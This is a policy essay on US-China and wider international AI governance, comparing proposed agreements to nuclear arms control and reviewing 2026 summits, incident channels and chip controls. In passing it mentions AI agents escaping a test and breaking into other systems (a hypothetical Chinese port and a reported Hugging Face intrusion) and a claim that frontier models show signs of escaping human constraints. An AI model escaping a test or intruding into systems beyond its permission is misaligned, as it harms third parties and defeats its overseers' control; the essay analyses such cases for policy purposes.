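Countries will want something in return for what they give up. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In exchange, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Slow progress on disarmament has been a grievance ever since. Sharing peaceful technology also carried a danger. India, which never joined the treaty, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 with plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had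 supplied for peaceful purposes.

Model weights are easier to handle than uranium in one respect, because a country can benefit from a model without holding its weights. A country that receives a reactor physically possesses it, but it can get most of the practical benefit of a closed model through the developer's service. It can also receive a new medicine developed with AI without any access to the model.

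The recipients would be right to worry about losing that access, as Fable's foreign users did in 2026. A promise of access means little unless it can survive a change of government in the country that hosts the model. Running copies in several member countries would make the promise more believable, but would also give thieves more places to steal the weights. Access to American models would not do much to persuade China, which has strong models of its own. Chips probably would, if China accepted monitoring of how it used them.

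### Enforcement

National governments would do most of the enforcement. A government can fine a company, shut down a data centre or imprison an executive, and no international body can do any of this in the United States or China. Amodei's November essay outlines American legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. In an agreement between the two countries, each could largely just promise to pass and enforce such laws, with a way to check that the other has done so.

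If a government itself breaks its promise, outsiders have fewer options. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and years of sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. The United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council, a problem Baruch wanted to solve by abolishing the veto for nuclear offences. If either country cheats, the main penalty is that the other stops complying too.

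The penalty for cheating deters only if the honest side can recover. If AI doubles the pace of research, three months of undetected work would yield six months of progress at the old pace. Americans usually worry about Chinese cheating, but China has at least as much reason to worry, because the United States has far more chips and would gain more from a sudden breach. Both countries would be safer if they reached an agreement before AI does most AI research, while a few months of cheating would still yield little.

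The United States and China could press other countries to follow a joint policy, because they and their partners make nearly all advanced chips and could refuse to supply anyone who rejected the limits. Withholding chips would not, however, let them force anyone to delete a model file they already had.

### Whether rivals can agree at all

US-Soviet arms control in the 1980s suggests that governments so suspicious of each other could make such a deal. In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in Geneva that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Neither trusted the other or gave up the wider contest, but two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty, and each let the other's inspectors watch.

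Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" did very little by itself. The inspected destruction of weapons that followed in the 1980s counted for much more. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022, and the next month Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. A similar statement about AI would have to be narrower than "nobody can win the AI race", since countries can win customers and military advantages from AI. A defensible version would be that neither country can win by building a superintelligence it can't control, or by releasing weapons that anyone can use.

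Reagan and Gorbachev already agreed that a nuclear war would be terrible, but leaders today disagree about whether superintelligence is near, whether people could control it, and whether it would give its owner lasting power. This difference supports sceptics of an agreement, because a president who believes that the winner of the AI race will dominate has little reason to sign one. An incident serious enough to frighten both governments might change that.

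### Power in a world body

An organisation strong enough to stop everyone else from building superintelligence might become too powerful. The authority Baruch proposed would have owned or managed the world's dangerous nuclear plants, and an AI equivalent that held the best models could dominate its members. Altman and Brockman see competition as protection against concentrated power, and they are persuasive on this point.

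An inspectorate is much less dangerous than a laboratory. The IAEA can report that a country is cheating, but it has no bombs to threaten anyone with. A body that tests models and tracks chips, without building models or keeping copies of weights, could leave development to competing companies in several countries. An international laboratory of the kind Marcus proposes would need stronger checks, because it would build the AI systems that people fear.

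Inspection can become oppressive. Toner's warning about fixed capabilities applies to treaties too, since inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines to control the same capability. Sixteen advanced chips is already the scale of a university department or a start-up. At some point the monitoring would do more harm than the capability. An agreement could set in advance the smallest machines that inspectors may monitor, and rely on resilience below that level. Members would then accept that some dangerous capabilities will spread, in exchange for less intrusive inspection.

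### Whose interest the word "humanity" serves

Appeals to humanity can also hide narrower aims. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but doesn't think the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A company in first place has the most to gain from rules that hold everyone where they are. Soviet officials similarly saw the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American nuclear monopoly.

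National security language deserves the same suspicion. Abiri describes OpenAI warning the US government in 2025 about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and argues that such warnings serve companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. OpenAI has used both kinds of language within two years, and an outsider can't learn much from either about what it will do.

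A proposer's sacrifices are better evidence. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. On METR's latest trend, the length of task that models can handle grows by about 9% in 14 days and 30% in six weeks. The delays are real sacrifices in a close commercial contest, but they are small compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

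All of them are also voluntary, and the companies can reverse them at any time. A company or government would give up more by accepting a limit that binds it before its rivals and is checked by inspectors it did not choose. A common ceiling would bind the United States before its rivals because the United States would reach it first.

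## What governments have agreed so far

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed that their governments would talk about AI and warn each other of serious incidents. They did not agree to limit what companies build or publish, or to let inspectors in. Claims of firmer commitments come from interviews and speeches, and the published texts don't support them.

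### Beijing in May

Reports of the Beijing summit conflict on whether the two sides reached any agreement on AI. Much of the confusion comes from a remark by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about what the two countries planned to do. *Trump Wraps China Visit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, quotes him as saying they would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors.

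The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the official American list of results, doesn't mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, and new boards for trade and investment. There was almost certainly no signed agreement on AI, because the White House would hardly have left one out of a list that includes renewed listings for beef plants. The new boards don't provide an agreement on AI either. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that the trade board deals with "non-sensitive goods", which seems to exclude AI, advanced chips and military technology.

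Bessent's protocol would have directly addressed the spread of dangerous capabilities only if it had restricted the release of open-weight models, which come mostly from Chinese companies.

Specialists in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought that Anthropic's Mythos had made both governments take the subject more seriously. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or a pretext for shutting China out. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real reason to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication. But Beijing's fear is of American companies at least as much as of terrorists. Triolo suggested in the same forum that Washington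 consider letting China share in the defensive uses of such models.

### Washington in September

Xi's state visit to Washington produced the only published commitments on AI. In *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), ChinaTechNews quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by" November 2026, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in" November. Both governments also announced a communication channel for incidents.

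"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, including systems that aren't superintelligent in the usual sense. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference is harmless, but it is a bad sign for a channel that relies on both sides describing an incident in the same way.

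On paper, the two governments have to hold one more exchange and set up a channel, but the channel has no date. Stan notes that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody knows what notice each side would give the other. Officials also have not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

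A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow is a better guide to what the channel lacks than the Cold War hotline, which some people compare it to. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. Each also promised advance notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. Those duties were specific enough for either side to know when the other had broken one. The term "AI incident" is less specific and could cover anything from a chatbot leaking customer data to a swarm of agents attacking a power grid.

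Even a vague channel could be useful. Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American company and break into a Chinese port's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Chinese investigators would trace the attack to American servers and might conclude that the US government had ordered it. A quick warning from US officials, with technical details, could prevent retaliation and help the port shut the agents out. But Chinese officials would have to answer the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

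The channel suits accidents with closed models, where a company notices the problem and can tell its government. It would help much less with a criminal running a downloaded model, because neither government would have anything to report until the damage appeared.

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) said Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

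### Whether the dialogue has met

American and Chinese officials have held the dialogue at least once, shortly before the leaders announced it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that it took place during the eighth round of trade talks in the United States. It was the first under that arrangement, but officials from the two countries had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Those talks did not become a regular series.

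The next round was to be in November, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed. Both sides let it be known what they wanted from it. Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The Chinese list comes from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, so both sides planned to take up concrete matters in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* sets out three:

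1. A shared classification of AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
2. Rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report.
3. A wider setting for AI talks, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for more countries.

The two agendas are reasonably compatible on testing and incidents. China's proposal on incidents is stricter than anything Washington has publicly described, since it includes consequences for failing to report them. Agreement on the wider setting is harder, because it leads towards the global governance that Kratsios ruled out.

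It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 24 November, Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that it was still due that month. The AI talks are also vulnerable because they are part of the trade talks. Both leaders want to keep the current trade truce, which expires in January 2027, but a new fight over tariffs or minerals could interrupt the AI talks.

### Shenzhen in November

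Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) takes its headline from an interview Trump gave to NBC. Trump said that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition". The headline overstates what they agreed, because guardrails that nobody has defined can't bind anyone.

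The Chinese accounts are no more specific. In Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi calls on both countries to coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account described no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), but that phrase does not require the plan to cover AI.

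On the same day, Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he conceded that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) treated his opposition as the main news of the day. A president can reject global regulation and still make a deal with one rival, and because the United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power, a deal between them could have a large effect even without other countries. Trump's wish to preserve the American lead is a bigger obstacle to such a deal than his opposition to global regulation.

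Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods comes close to this, but companies would still be free to ignore what the governments learned.

### Competition in the same weeks

The United States tightened its chip controls while the talks went on. It limited remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Eight days later, Caixin reported that Washington had put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba, on its export blacklist. Both measures target ways around the earlier controls.

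The United States is also organising its allies. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia, but not China. The declaration is political and has no penalties, but it shows which countries Washington wants to build AI with.

China also has leverage. It had suspended its export controls on rare earths, minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, only until November 2026, and the Shenzhen meeting did not resolve the dispute. Neither government stopped hostile measures to prepare for a summit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that before the Beijing meeting, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that had helped Iran strike American forces.

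None of this makes cooperation impossible. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed arms control treaties with it. But unlike the chip rules, which carry penalties for companies that break them, what the leaders agreed about AI carries no penalties for anyone who ignores it. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

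### China's case for global governance

China's official position sounds much closer to a humanity-level approach than America's. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the organisation at that year's APEC summit and spoke of making AI a public good for the international community. In July 2026 he called for shared governance rules and technical standards. At the White House in September he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

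This language serves China's interests well. The 2023 initiative opposes "exclusive groups" and barriers in the AI supply chain, which describes American export controls. An organisation in Shanghai would give China influence over standards, and poorer countries that want access to AI are natural supporters. China would also gain from a common ceiling because it would bind the United States first. Beijing has so far offered no major concession, such as allowing foreign inspectors into its laboratories or accepting an international limit on the models its companies publish.

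The best evidence of real concern is what the Party tells its own members. The November essay in the Party journal *Qiushi*, whose title translates as "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", warned about human survival and said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* is written mainly for officials, so the warning was probably not meant to win over foreigners.

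It doesn't settle the matter, because an essay on global governance is also an argument for China's proposals. But the two readings are compatible. If Lee is right about the reaction to Mythos, Chinese officials fear AI partly because the most dangerous systems belong to someone else. That fear is both selfish and sincere, and a government that feels it could keep an agreement for as long as the agreement made it safer. Washington could test Beijing's willingness by offering a limit that binds both countries and seeing whether Beijing accepts checks on compliance. So far Washington has not publicly made such an offer.

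But Beijing also wants to use AI. Lee expects China to write rules for AI agents while speeding up their deployment, because it sees agents as a chance to leap ahead.

### Countries outside the two powers

Britain has made the most ambitious recent proposal. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

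Disclosure to all G20 members would improve on a private channel between Washington and Beijing, since an escaped model could just as easily damage Brazil or India. Independent checks would go further than anything Trump and Xi have discussed. But the compact is still an aim with no text, and the G20 works by consensus. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Burnham could get every member to sign a very general statement, or get a stronger one without the United States. Britain has also put international principles ahead of its own AI law, so for now it is asking others for commitments that its own companies don't face.

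The European Union, by contrast, started with law. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, including open-weight models, have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU can fine companies that sell in Europe, but it has much less power over a company that publishes its model weights online and has no European business.

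Most other governments have worked through the United Nations. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. When it voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel can assess evidence, but it can't inspect a laboratory or stop a model's release. The vote shows wide support for some shared process, but that support achieves little without the United States, which has the strongest models.

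### What fear of third parties has achieved

Fear of accidents and terrorists has led the US and China to begin talks that hardly existed a year ago. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September summit mainly for its working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. Three days after the visit, the Chinese government said it was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Fudan University calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

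The fear has not yet cost either government anything. A warning channel leaves the American lead intact and lets Chinese companies go on publishing models. Every step that would give up an advantage is still missing:

| What a shared approach would need | Closest step so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of accidents | The incident channel | A definition, a time limit and named staff |
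| Limits on building frontier models | Undefined "minimum guardrails" | Any agreed level or speed |
| Limits on publishing dangerous models | Bessent's protocol idea in May | A text, and any mention of open weights |
| Ways to check compliance | A plan to exchange testing methods | Access for inspectors |
| Shared defences | Suggestions from outside experts | Money, and a trusted way to report software flaws |
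| Rules for military AI | A 2024 statement on nuclear weapons | Almost everything else |

The two governments didn't mention non-state actors, whom Bessent had named in May, in the AI commitments they published in September. They didn't mention open-weight models either, although these are the main way such groups could get a dangerous capability without stealing it. Both governments have reasons to avoid the subject, since large companies in both countries profit from open models.

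Governments have agreed on almost as little about military use. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no means of verification and doesn't cover AI that picks conventional targets or attacks computer networks, which armies are more likely to use. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China did not. The September summit sped up work on military crisis communications, which could help commanders explain an AI system's mistake afterward but places no limit on the systems themselves.
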